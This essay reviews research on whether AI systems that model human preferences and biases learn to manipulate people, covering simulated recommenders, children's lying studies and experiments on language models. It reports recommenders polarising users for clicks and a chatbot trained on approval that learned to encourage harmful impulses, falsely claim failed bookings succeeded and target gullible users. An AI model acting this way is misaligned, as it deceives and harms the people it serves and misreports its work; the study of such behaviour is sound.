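A system that could tell a person's wants from their mistakes would know both what the person wants and where they tend to go wrong in pursuing it. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that knowing where people go wrong is more dangerous than knowing what they want, however powerful the system is. They conclude that developers should have a system learn people's preferences directly, rather than teach it people's biases so that it can infer their preferences.

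### The premises

The argument uses the notation of the impossibility result. A person's preferences R and planner p together determine the policy π, but someone who sees only the policy cannot tell which preferences and planner produced it. Gorman and Armstrong write this as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of how much someone would learn by finding out a variable's value.

They also assume that an observer who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the preferences. In the example of the woman and the crisps, suppose the observer knows that she acts on her wants to the usual degree (β = 1), that the pull of temptation is 2, and that she eats crisps on 73% of evenings. The observer can then calculate that her want, d, is −1, which means she would rather not eat them. Gorman and Armstrong admit that this step fails for some formal definitions of a planner. For example, it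 fails for someone who acts purely out of habit.

The next premise is that knowing someone's policy gives power over them. A debt collector who knows which of twelve letters will make a man pay can send that letter without knowing why it works. Because R and p both shape π, a system that learns about either also learns something about what people will do, so even a system that studies only what people want gets better at influencing them.

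The last premise separates preferences from irrationalities. Suppose a system has a goal and needs a person's cooperation. If it knows only her preferences, it can get her cooperation only by offering her something she wants, so she gets a decent trade. If it knows only her irrationalities, it has nothing to offer and can only exploit her. For a system with limited power and goals that differ from ours, Gorman and Armstrong therefore consider preferences the safest thing to know, the policy more dangerous, and irrationalities alone the worst.

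They also apply the argument to systems that programmers are still trying to align with human preferences. Nobody can write down in advance all the normative assumptions such a system needs, so the programmers will try some, see what the system does, and add more. Until the programmers finish, the system's goals are wrong, and if it has become good at predicting people, it might prevent them from finishing. An earlier paper by Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a system that learns its objective while pursuing it can have an incentive to manipulate the learning process. For instance, an assistant rewarded for serving whichever drink its owner prefers could gain by persuading the owner to prefer the drink that is easier to make.

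The weakest premise is that a system which knows only what people want will offer them fair trades. Someone with that knowledge can threaten to take away what you want, as a kidnapper does, or falsely promise to provide it. A seriously ill man who pays for a fake cure may be reasoning well from what the seller told him. The seller had to know that the man wanted to live and what he would believe, but not any of his biases. Knowledge of preferences leads to fair trades only where the system cannot threaten or lie. Gorman and Armstrong's simulation meets this condition, because a system in it can only choose a video.

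### The simulated recommender

Each day, the simulation generates 1,000 random videos, and a recommender picks one to offer to a user. The recommender earns a reward of 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 otherwise. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe the features of a video that people care about, such as its genre, story and characters. Another five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers and list formats. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for what they enjoy and five for how susceptible they are to the tricks.

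ΔR is the distance between the video and the user's preferences (the square root of the sum of the five squared differences), and Δp is the same distance for irrationalities. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

A perfect match on both counts gives 100%, and the chance falls as either distance grows. The value to the user of watching depends on preferences alone:

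10 − 100ΔR²

Any other use of the user's time has a value of 0, so a video is worth watching only if ΔR² is below 0.1.

A recommender that lacks some of the user's numbers has to estimate them. It generates 1,000 random possible users and gives more weight to those who would probably have watched and skipped the same videos as the real user. It then offers the video with the highest weighted chance of being watched in full. It never offers a less promising video just to learn more about the user.

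Gorman and Armstrong compared five recommenders and averaged the results over 150 users. Four of the recommenders are designed to maximise completed views and differ only in the information they start with. The fifth, labelled "aligned", always offers the video that best fits the user's preferences.

| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing at first | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative, between the next two |
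| Knows preferences | Between the first and the omniscient one | Least negative, but worsens as it learns |
| Knows irrationalities | The same as the one that knows preferences | Most negative, but improves as it learns |
| Omniscient (knows both) | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Aligned | About 46% | About +3 |

The aligned recommender gets fewer views because it recommends the video a user would enjoy most, which often lacks the tricks that would get them to watch it.

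The omniscient recommender typically picks a video that matches the user's preferences fairly well but that the user would have done slightly better to skip. A 77% chance of viewing corresponds to a total squared distance of about 0.26. Preferences and tricks count equally towards this total, so about half of it, 0.13, should be distance from the user's preferences. Such a video is worth −3 to someone who watches it, or about −2.4 per day if days without viewing count as 0.

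### One choice between two videos

A single choice can be worse than the averages indicate. Suppose the recommender has to choose between two videos. Video A is a slow documentary on a subject the user loves, and Video B is a list of celebrity mishaps with a cliffhanger before every item.

| Video | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance of watching | Value if watched | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 58% | +5 | +2.9 |
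| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 74% | −15 | −11.1 |

A recommender rewarded for completed views picks B because it has a 74% chance of being completed, compared with 58% for the alternative. Its calculation leaves out the 15 points of value the user loses each time they complete B. Over 100 such days, the recommender would get 74 completed views instead of 58, while the user would lose about 1,100 points instead of gaining about 290.

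How soon the recommender picks B depends on the information it has. If it has information only about the user's irrationalities, and its estimates favor neither video on preferences, it picks B on the first day. If it has information only about the user's preferences, and its estimates favor neither video on tricks, it starts with A. A is ahead by 0.20 on preferences and B is ahead by 0.45 on tricks. Because the two squared distances are added together, the recommender will switch to B once it estimates that B's lead on tricks is more than 0.20.

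### Trial and error, and planning from a known weakness

Both recommenders end up offering B, but the one that started with a list of the user's weaknesses seems more explicitly manipulative. A hypothetical online shop that sends a customer special offers shows what "explicitly" could mean here. One program tries different hours, finds that she buys most at three in the morning, and keeps sending offers then, without representing any reason why she buys at that hour. Another program contains a model of the customer in which tiredness makes her impulsive. It reads in her messages that she has just had a baby, and it sends its first offer at three in the morning.

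Both offers work by bypassing her judgement. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* imagines an Instagram algorithm that shows viewers more and more right-wing propaganda because their strong reactions keep them scrolling. It suggests that this is literally manipulation, even if nobody intended it, because the algorithm bypasses the viewers' rational decision-making. On this view, an algorithm can manipulate people by trial and error alone.

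A program that plans using a model of a customer's weakness is more dangerous in some ways than one that learns by trial and error. It can succeed the first time, whereas trial and error involves many failures, each of which gives the customer a chance to notice. It can also use the same model in new situations. If it models her tiredness, it could use that to sell her insurance or to time a request for a donation, while the trial-and-error program would have to discover each of these separately. But engineers who want to stop the exploitation may find it easier to delete an entry about tiredness than to find a behavior spread across millions of learned numbers.

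Gorman and Armstrong's simulation does not capture this difference. Every recommender in it models each user with ten numbers, including the one that starts with no information about users, and the four that maximise views treat a preference exactly as they treat an irrationality. The omniscient recommender exploits users' weaknesses, but it would offer the same videos if someone swapped the "preference" and "irrationality" labels on its numbers.

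Their idea of grounded knowledge comes closer. An algorithm has grounded knowledge if it can connect the symbols in its data to things in the world. Suppose someone searches "should I worry that my nose is still dripping after last night's fight". Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from searches, might have counted this as a sign of flu because it didn't understand the sentence.

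The simulated recommenders also receive a timeline of each video's features and the point at which the user stopped watching, but they use only the average of each feature and whether the user finished. A person with the same data might guess that the user gave up at the part they liked least. To imitate this, Gorman and Armstrong built another recommender that learns one of the user's ten numbers, picked at random, each time the user rejects a video. It started level with the recommender that began with none of the numbers, soon overtook the two that began with five, and approached the omniscient one. This is unsurprising, since on average it takes only six or seven rejections to reveal five different numbers, and about 29 to reveal all ten.

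Gorman and Armstrong worry that a system with a lot of data could suddenly become much more powerful if it learned what the data meant. The simulation shows how useful such knowledge would be to a recommender, but because the program simply gives the recommender the right numbers, it does not show that a real system would gain that knowledge suddenly.

### Manipulation as leading people into their own mistakes

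If trial and error can be manipulative, a definition of manipulation cannot depend on what the system plans. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann define it only by what happens to the person. They begin with a program that shows people manipulative adverts, records that they buy the product, and infers that they really like it. The program has confused what people want (their reward function, R) with what they do (their policy, π). A person's policy includes how they act when manipulated, so one can hold R fixed and look for situations in which the policy serves R badly.

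They define a system as "overriding" a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their policy leads to high regret, measured by those preferences. They use the term for everything from misleading adverts to drug injections and coercive brain surgery. In the two-video example, offering B instead of A lowers the user's expected value by about 14 points, so a recommender that offers B overrides the user's preferences if we count a regret of 14 as high.

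This definition uses only harm, one of the four features that researchers associate with manipulation. It therefore covers some things that few people would call manipulation, such as lending a car to a terrible driver, and leaves out a covert trick that gets someone to eat better. But it covers manipulation by true statements, a difficult case for many definitions. The essay *How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that truthfulness cannot separate manipulation from explanation, because an honest expert also simplifies, leaves things out and chooses what to emphasise.

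A comment below the essay gives an example with two gambling machines. Suppose you think the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2, but they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. Someone shows you a long list of genuine results from the second machine. You learn that it pays 2/3, so you switch to the first, which you still believe pays 1. Your beliefs are now more accurate, but you earn less. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition counts this as a small harm, which you would miss if you only checked whether the list was true.

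Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their definition has no natural starting point. If a system could make a man perfectly rational and does not, he ends up with more regret than he might have had, so leaving him alone counts as overriding his preferences, while forcibly curing him of his bad habits does not. They also acknowledge that their formalism does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination, the things most people would want to protect in such a case.

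Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a system whose only aim is to satisfy someone's preferences may have a reason to override them. Suppose a man's life scores 50 out of 100 by his own preferences. An assistant could change him so that he acts like someone who loves counting blades of grass. It could satisfy that new want completely, for a score of 100, and the counting would take so little of his day that his life would still score 49.8 by his original preferences. The assistant assigns a 99% probability that the new want would not really be his. The expected score from changing him is therefore 0.99 × 49.8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 50.3, which is higher than the 50 from leaving him alone, so the assistant changes him. If he is also irrational, the assistant has a further reason to take over, because it could pursue his original preferences better than he does. Other researchers have argued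 that a helpful robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument.

### How much the simulation proves

In the simulation, preferences and irrationalities affect the chance of watching in exactly the same way, so the recommender that knows preferences and the one that knows irrationalities get equally many views, as Gorman and Armstrong point out. The two differ in their effect on the user only because the formula for value includes ΔR and leaves out Δp. The result that knowing irrationalities is more dangerous therefore follows from how the model defines value. The definition is sensible, but it means the simulation illustrates the argument and does not test it. In reality, a system might find people's weaknesses much easier or much harder to learn than their tastes. Being exploited may also be unpleasant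 in itself, which the model ignores, as Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge.

Whether users end up worse off than if they had done something else depends on the value Gorman and Armstrong chose for a perfectly matched video, which was 10. If it were 15, the omniscient recommender would make the same choices, but the average user would gain about 1.5 a day instead of losing 2.4. If it were more than about 27, the omniscient recommender would be better for users than the aligned one, simply because they would watch more. The more robust finding is that a recommender that maximises views will give up some of the user's enjoyment to get more views.

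A recommender's initial knowledge matters less over time. All four recommenders that maximise views approach the same behaviour as they learn, and the one that started out knowing the user's preferences becomes worse for the user. Even that recommender leaves users worse off overall, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a system must offer a decent trade. Withholding information about biases therefore delays exploitation but does not prevent it. A delay could still be useful if a system deals with each person only once, or if programmers need to correct it before it becomes too capable.

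The effect on users depends heavily on the recommender's objective. The omniscient recommender knows the user's preferences as well as the aligned one does, yet users get −2.4 from the omniscient recommender and +3 from the aligned one. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls theory of mind "dual-use" because it makes a system better at both satisfying people's goals and manipulating people.

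A recommender with a good objective can use knowledge of the user's irrationalities to help them. Suppose a third video, C, has ΔR² = 0.06 and Δp² = 0.05. The aligned recommender still offers A, which is slightly closer to the user's tastes. But the user would watch C 90% of the time, which gives it an expected value of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for A. A recommender that maximised the user's expected value would choose C, but only if it had a model of which tricks work on this user. Teachers do something similar when they end a lesson on a cliffhanger.

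This is a problem for the claim that a system is always safer if it knows less about biases. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) recommends learning preferences over biases "at all power and alignment levels". A defender could reply that nobody knows how to give a powerful system exactly the right objective, so for now it is wise to limit what a system with a wrong one can do. That precaution is reasonable, but it only justifies keeping knowledge of biases from systems whose objectives we do not trust.

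### Whether a system can learn preferences without learning mistakes

Armstrong advises that a system should learn preferences that are labelled as preferences, but this may be impossible without also revealing mistakes. Suppose a developer tells a system that the woman with the crisps would rather not eat them (d = −1) and that she acts on her wants to the usual degree (β = 1). If the system sees her eat them on 73% of evenings, it can work out that the pull of temptation is 2, so labelling her preference has also given the system a measurement of her weakness.

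In general, a system that knows a person's preferences (R) and observes their behaviour (π) can calculate how much regret that behaviour leads to in each situation, and so identify where the person goes wrong. It would lack this information only if it never saw what the person did, and a recommender can hardly avoid seeing what people watch. Gorman and Armstrong accept that learning someone's preferences generally reveals more about their behaviour, so they would like a system to know as much as possible about R and as little as possible about π.

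Learning preferences first still has some advantage if developers can stop the learning early. A system that has learned someone's preferences can act on them without finding out anything more. A system that learns someone's biases first must combine them with the person's behaviour to deduce their preferences before it can help, and by then it knows everything it would need to exploit that person.

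They could do so for simple preferences, such as a nut allergy or a love of westerns, which people can state without mentioning any mistakes. But many of the normative assumptions a system needs are about mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong themselves give the example of an instruction to idealise a person's preferences by removing their unconscious prejudices and fears. A system could not follow that instruction without learning what the person is prejudiced about and afraid of.

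### The opposite advice

Kleinberg and colleagues think engineers should put more psychology into their algorithms. They want mathematical models of how people's actions depart from what they want, because knowing that tired people make more mistakes is not enough without knowing how many more.

One example is impatience. Someone may prefer $5 today to $10 tomorrow, but prefer $10 next Sunday to $5 next Saturday. Economists model this by reducing the value of anything that is not immediate. Suppose the reduction is 60% for one man. Ten dollars tomorrow then feels like $4, so he takes the $5 today. When both payments are a week away, they feel like $4 and $2, so he waits for the larger one. A savings app with this estimate could ask him to decide a week in advance, while a lender could use it to make an offer at the last moment, when he is most likely to accept bad terms.

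The same is true of the survey data that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. They imagine learning from a small sample that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The maker of a smart pantry could use this to order fewer Doritos for the 50-year-olds, but a snack company could use it to find the people who have trouble stopping.

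The two papers disagree partly because they assume different objectives. The pantry's maker does well only if customers stay happy, and Kleinberg and colleagues say there is no inference problem if the goal is simply to maximise engagement. Gorman and Armstrong's recommender has that goal. They note that maximising engagement does not serve the company well either, since a company would care more about keeping its users over the long term. Real businesses are usually somewhere in between, and one that collects data on its customers' weaknesses to help them may later change its strategy or owner.

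For systems that observe the same people for a long time, Kleinberg and colleagues have the better argument. A pantry designed to help its users needs a model of their biases to distinguish Doritos from milk, but one designed to exploit them can find what sells by trial and error. Gorman and Armstrong's warning is more persuasive when a system has no history with a person, or when it could use information about their weaknesses to sell them something it has never tried to sell them before.

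## Whether manipulation needs a theory of mind, and whether a theory of mind leads to it

Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommenders exploited their users because the simulation rewarded completed views, and the recommenders that had more information about users did so sooner. This leaves open whether learning to understand people makes someone more likely to manipulate them, and whether a system with no understanding of people could manipulate them anyway. Most of the evidence on the first question comes from studies of children.

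### Teaching honest children to lie

Children who do well on theory-of-mind tasks also tend to lie more, but age or intelligence might explain both. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether theory of mind causes lying by teaching it to children who did not lie.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game that Ding and colleagues first used to find honest children. Each child picked a favourite sticker and learned that she could keep it only if she won ten candies. In each round, she hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup she pointed to, so she could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong one. The researchers selected 42 children,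 aged about three, who had told the truth in all ten rounds.

They randomly assigned these children to six sessions of either theory-of-mind training or tasks about quantities, held every other day. In the theory-of-mind sessions, a child would see a pencil box, guess that it held pencils, and find out that it didn't. She then had to say what someone else would think was inside. These sessions were about what people know and believe, and did not include the candy game. Afterwards, the trained children were more likely than the others to lie about the candy, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

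This is good evidence that theory of mind can cause lying, but the sticker had already given every child in the study a reason to lie before the training gave some of them a way to do it. The untrained children were also learning. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that both of Ding's groups lied more and more over six days of repeated testing, with the trained group staying ahead.

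Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on kind lies. They gave children of nine and ten a disappointing present and selected 66 who admitted they didn't like it. About half of them then spent four weekly sessions discussing what the characters in some stories thought and felt. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than the others to pretend to like a bad present, but the effect was gone after six months. The stories included one about persuasion and one about a double bluff, and the children also discussed what a character could say to change someone's mind. So they had practised influencing people as well as understanding them, which makes the result a little harder to interpret than Ding's.

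Theory of mind seems to help with both selfish and generous lies. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found small associations, of about the same size, between theory of mind and each kind of lie. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hiding game so that 109 preschoolers could lie to win something for another person, and the lying was again related to how well the children understood false beliefs.

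*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, to see which abilities predicted later lying. Two parts of theory of mind did, understanding that other people may want different things and understanding that they may not know what you know. Understanding false beliefs did not predict lying, so it may not be the most important part. This makes some sense in the candy game, where a child can see most of her opportunity to lie once she realises that the experimenter doesn't know where the candy is. Self-control also predicted lying, perhaps because the child has to stop herself from pointing to the right cup.

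Theory of mind should help with honest persuasion too. If a boy wants a puppy and his mother is worried about vet's bills, he will do better to offer his pocket money than to tell her how sweet puppies are. Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013), in *I can talk you into it*, linked theory of mind to persuasion in young children. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Candida Peterson and colleagues gave theory-of-mind tests to 167 children aged 3 to 12, some of them deaf or autistic, and had them try to persuade someone in an unscripted conversation. In every group, older children gave fuller and more informative arguments. Studies like these cannot easily show whether theory of mind makes children persuasive or arguing with people teaches them about minds, and it could well be both. In 2018, Ding and colleagues reported that teaching children to deceive in the hiding game improved their theory of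 mind, the reverse of the effect they had found earlier.

### Skill and motive

If understanding people led to manipulating them, the best mind-readers should be the most manipulative, and on the whole they aren't.

Studies have linked bullying to both good and poor theory of mind. In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham tested 193 children aged seven to ten on stories about what characters think and feel. The ringleaders among the bullies did better than their followers, their victims, and the children who stood up for the victims. This surprised people who thought bullies were socially clumsy. Sania Shakoor and colleagues followed more than 2,000 British twins and reported in 2012 that children with a poorer theory of mind at five were more likely to be involved in bullying at twelve, as bullies or as victims. Both findings could be right, because turning a class against a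 child takes more understanding of other people than hitting the child does.

Psychologists measure Machiavellianism, a personality trait, by asking adults about their cynicism and willingness to use other people. Tünde Paal and Tamas Bereczkei (2007) found no correlation between this trait and skill at mind-reading, and Minna Lyons and colleagues (2010) found a negative one. These results suggest that people who are good at mind-reading are not especially inclined to use it to manipulate others. They don't show that mind-reading is useless to a manipulator, because the questionnaires measure willingness to manipulate rather than skill at it.

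Results on cheating in children are also mixed. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites one finding that preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores cheated less in a guessing game, and another that children who understood what other people know were more likely to cheat.

The most useful lesson from this research for machines is that either the skill or the motive can exist without the other. Ding's three-year-olds already wanted the sticker, and a machine's training objective plays a role similar to that desire. As with Gorman and Armstrong's recommenders, the objective largely determines whether knowing more about people helps or harms them.

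The size of the effect in children is weak evidence about machines. Children who could lie often hold back because they are fond of someone or afraid of getting caught, whereas a program has only the restraints its training gave it. A program can also play a game millions of times, rather than the ten times a child plays it, so it has far more chances to find out what works without understanding why.

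### Manipulation by counting clicks

A cuckoo chick gets a reed warbler to feed it by making a rapid call that sounds like a whole nest of hungry warblers. Nobody supposes that the chick thinks about what the warbler believes. Cuckoos whose calls worked survived more often, and over many generations this was enough to produce a call that exploits the warbler's instincts.

Training can do the same for a recommender system. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a program that recommends 30 political articles to a user, one at a time. It chooses each article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source and earns one point for every click. Its only information is six numbers, which record how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user has clicked.

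Every simulated user has a hidden probability of clicking on each kind of article. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also gave the users a weakness. When the program shows them an article from the opposing side, they become more attached to their own side and more likely to click on its articles from then on, up to a 75% chance.

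A program that considered only the next click would never show this user a right-wing article, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking on it, compared with 40% for a left-wing one. Over 30 articles, though, annoying the user first can produce more clicks. To take an illustrative figure, say each right-wing article makes the user a tenth more likely to click on left-wing ones. Recommending only left-wing articles would produce an average of 12 clicks. Starting with seven right-wing articles would produce less than one click from those seven, but would raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles would then produce about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

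Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their program by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. With left-wing users, the trained program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, for much of the second quarter, and left-wing articles for most of the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it mostly recommended what they had liked from the start.

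The program has no representation of what anyone believes, or even of what politics is. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A human editor who knew this would recommend different articles to them next, but the program treats them as the same user. It can still polarise people like Alice if a certain pattern of recommendations is followed by more clicks.

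Kasirzadeh and Evans define this behaviour without referring to beliefs or plans. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where its recommendations could not change people's preferences. In that world, the recommender would have no reason to show a left-wing user so many right-wing articles. Some stricter definitions of manipulation would exclude such a program because it has no intent, but it does covertly change what people want in order to get more clicks.

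### How far the field evidence goes

The simulation shows that manipulation doesn't need a theory of mind, but it doesn't show that real recommenders manipulate people this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the program only had to find it. They based the effect partly on a 2018 experiment in which Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared opposing political views. Republicans became noticeably more conservative, but the change among Democrats wasn't statistically significant. In the simulation, however, users on both sides react in the same way.

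The program's strategy also earned it little extra reward. A much cruder recommender, which chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per article, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their program kept learning the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a company might be able to switch to the safer strategy without losing much. However, about a third of the crude recommender's random choices would have come from the opposing side, so it probably owed some of its success to accidentally polarising people.

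Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found something similar in a different simulation. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed its users' preferences towards a single point, where they were easier to satisfy. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only users' current wants, did this too, but less strongly. Making a system short-sighted therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because showing people more of what they already like can also change them. The researchers measured harm by how far users' preferences ended up from where random recommendations would have left them, and by this measure the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one.

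When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how much of this kind of influence occurs in practice. Experiments since then have given mixed results. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In an experiment reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of more than 1,200 people for ten days. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility towards the other party came to feel about two points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale.

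A feed's content can therefore affect people, at least slightly and briefly. But neither experiment tested whether a recommender had learned to change people because the change brought in more clicks. Testing that would require comparing a platform's recommender with one whose training could not reward it for changing users, and probably only the platform could make that comparison.

### A chatbot trained for approval

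Unlike the click-counting program, language models have learned a good deal about people from text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers reward such a model for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well almost all the time. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones. They did this in four settings.

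| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a strong temptation, such as drugs or violence | Encourage it and stop mentioning the harm |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
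| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

Much of this depends on how the simulated users rated the chatbot. In the advice setting, users who took up the harmful habit always enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, all the users at first rewarded the chatbot for supporting their worst impulses, although many real people would prefer a difficult truth.

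The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Most of them rated good advice highly, and as few as 2% rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. In one comparison, the researchers gave it almost identical descriptions of two users, one of whom came across as independent and the other as gullible. It gave the harmful reply only to the gullible user.

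A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose sensible advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, the three possible strategies perform as follows.

| Strategy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 79.2% |
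| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

A company that looked only at overall approval would see an improvement of one percentage point. It would probably not notice the harm in ordinary safety tests either. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the chatbot trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible, and its scores were no different from the original model's.

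They also tried having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The chatbot found this new tactic during further training, so, like the cuckoo, it may not have planned anything, although switching tactics when one stops working can be a sign of planning.

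No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the result depends only on a small minority of real users rewarding a chatbot for harmful replies. That seems a reasonable assumption for a product with millions of users. It is harder to know whether those users would be as easy to identify as the simulated ones, whose descriptions the researchers wrote to suggest gullibility.

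### Whether telling users apart is already mind-reading

The chatbot treated gullible and independent users differently. A person who did that would be using a theory of mind, but the chatbot could simply have learned to respond to certain cues. If all the susceptible users happened to mention a cat, for example, it could learn to give harmful encouragement to anyone who mentioned one, and it would get the same approval without attributing mental states to anyone. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot still targeted susceptible users when their descriptions no longer indicated that they were gullible, so it can evidently use other cues. They compare the result to a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears.

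After a few clicks, the click-counting recommender could also separate left-wing users from right-wing ones, using six numbers that amount to a very crude user model. It would be odd to call this a theory of mind, because the numbers describe only what the user has done. The program does not represent beliefs, so it cannot predict what someone would do if they believed something else.

The case of the chatbot is less clear, because language models do have internal representations of what characters believe, and training for approval could make use of them. To look for signs of this, Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. With susceptible users, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and it quite often seemed willing to deceive users for their own good. It sometimes correctly cited the user's character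 as the reason for treating them differently. This looks like reasoning about minds, but what a model writes in a scratchpad may not be what produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues suspect that training had distorted the reasoning to fit whatever earned approval.

A better test would be to change the cues. If the chatbot relies on a concept of gullibility, it should also pick out users who show gullibility in ways that never appeared in training, such as a man who asks the chatbot's permission before he phones his sister. If it responds only to phrases from its training, it should miss such users.

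The booking setting could be used for an even more direct test. The chatbot lied about the error, which only makes sense if the user hasn't seen it. But none of the users in the experiment could see the error, so the chatbot never had to work out which users knew about it, and a habit of always claiming success would have produced the same lie. Researchers could show the error to half of the users and tell the chatbot which ones. If it then lied only to those who hadn't seen the error, it would be doing what Ding's children did when they lied to someone whose eyes had been closed. That would count as a rudimentary theory of mind.

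### What a theory of mind adds

A system can manipulate people without a theory of mind, and even a person with an excellent one may never manipulate anybody. But a theory of mind can make a manipulator much more capable.

A theory of mind reduces the need for trial and error. In Ding's experiment, the untrained children lost a candy every time they told the truth, and they too lied more as the days went by. Some of them may have worked out from these losses that pointing to the wrong cup would let them keep the candy. The trained children started lying sooner, after learning about false beliefs from a pencil box that held something else.

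The children also applied what they had learned to a different game with a different purpose. They had learned something general about other people, that someone who hasn't looked inside a box won't know what is in it. The click-counting recommender's learning transferred in a more limited way. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on four users it had not been trained on, including one with more extreme views than any in its training, and it polarised the partisans among them in the same way as before. But these users had the same weakness as the old ones, and the program was choosing from the same three sources. If the new users had grown bored with politics instead of angry, it would have had to start learning again. A system that understood why opposing views make some people angry could guess which of the new users would stop reading instead.

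The third advantage is planning ahead. The booking chatbot's lie was a poor one, because the customer would find out when no ticket arrived. Its conversations lasted only two turns, so it never had to deal with the consequences. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, the training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harmful behaviour. A chatbot that tracked the customer's beliefs could foresee that she would check her email that evening and start to doubt what she had been told. It might then tell her that confirmations can take a week. Wimmer and Perner's older children could already reason about what a rival would do on hearing a lie, and making a lie last takes several more steps of the same reasoning.

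## Experiments on mind-reading and persuasion in language models

A spectator who sees Sally leave the room and Anne move the marble can infer that Sally still believes it is in the basket and will look there. Anne has a harder job if she wants Sally to make this mistake, because she must work backwards from the action she wants to the events that would cause it. She has to wait until Sally has gone, move the marble, and finish before Sally comes back.

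In most tests of theory of mind, the language model is only an observer. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, argue that a model could pass such tests by using a rule of thumb, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". They use the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to plan changes in someone else's mind, which a manipulator would need.

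### The MindGames task

To test for this ability, Moore and colleagues built MindGames, in which a persuader tries to talk a target into one of three proposals. In one version, the proposals are for a school lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things: the cost to the school, the students' choice of food and the suffering of animals. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

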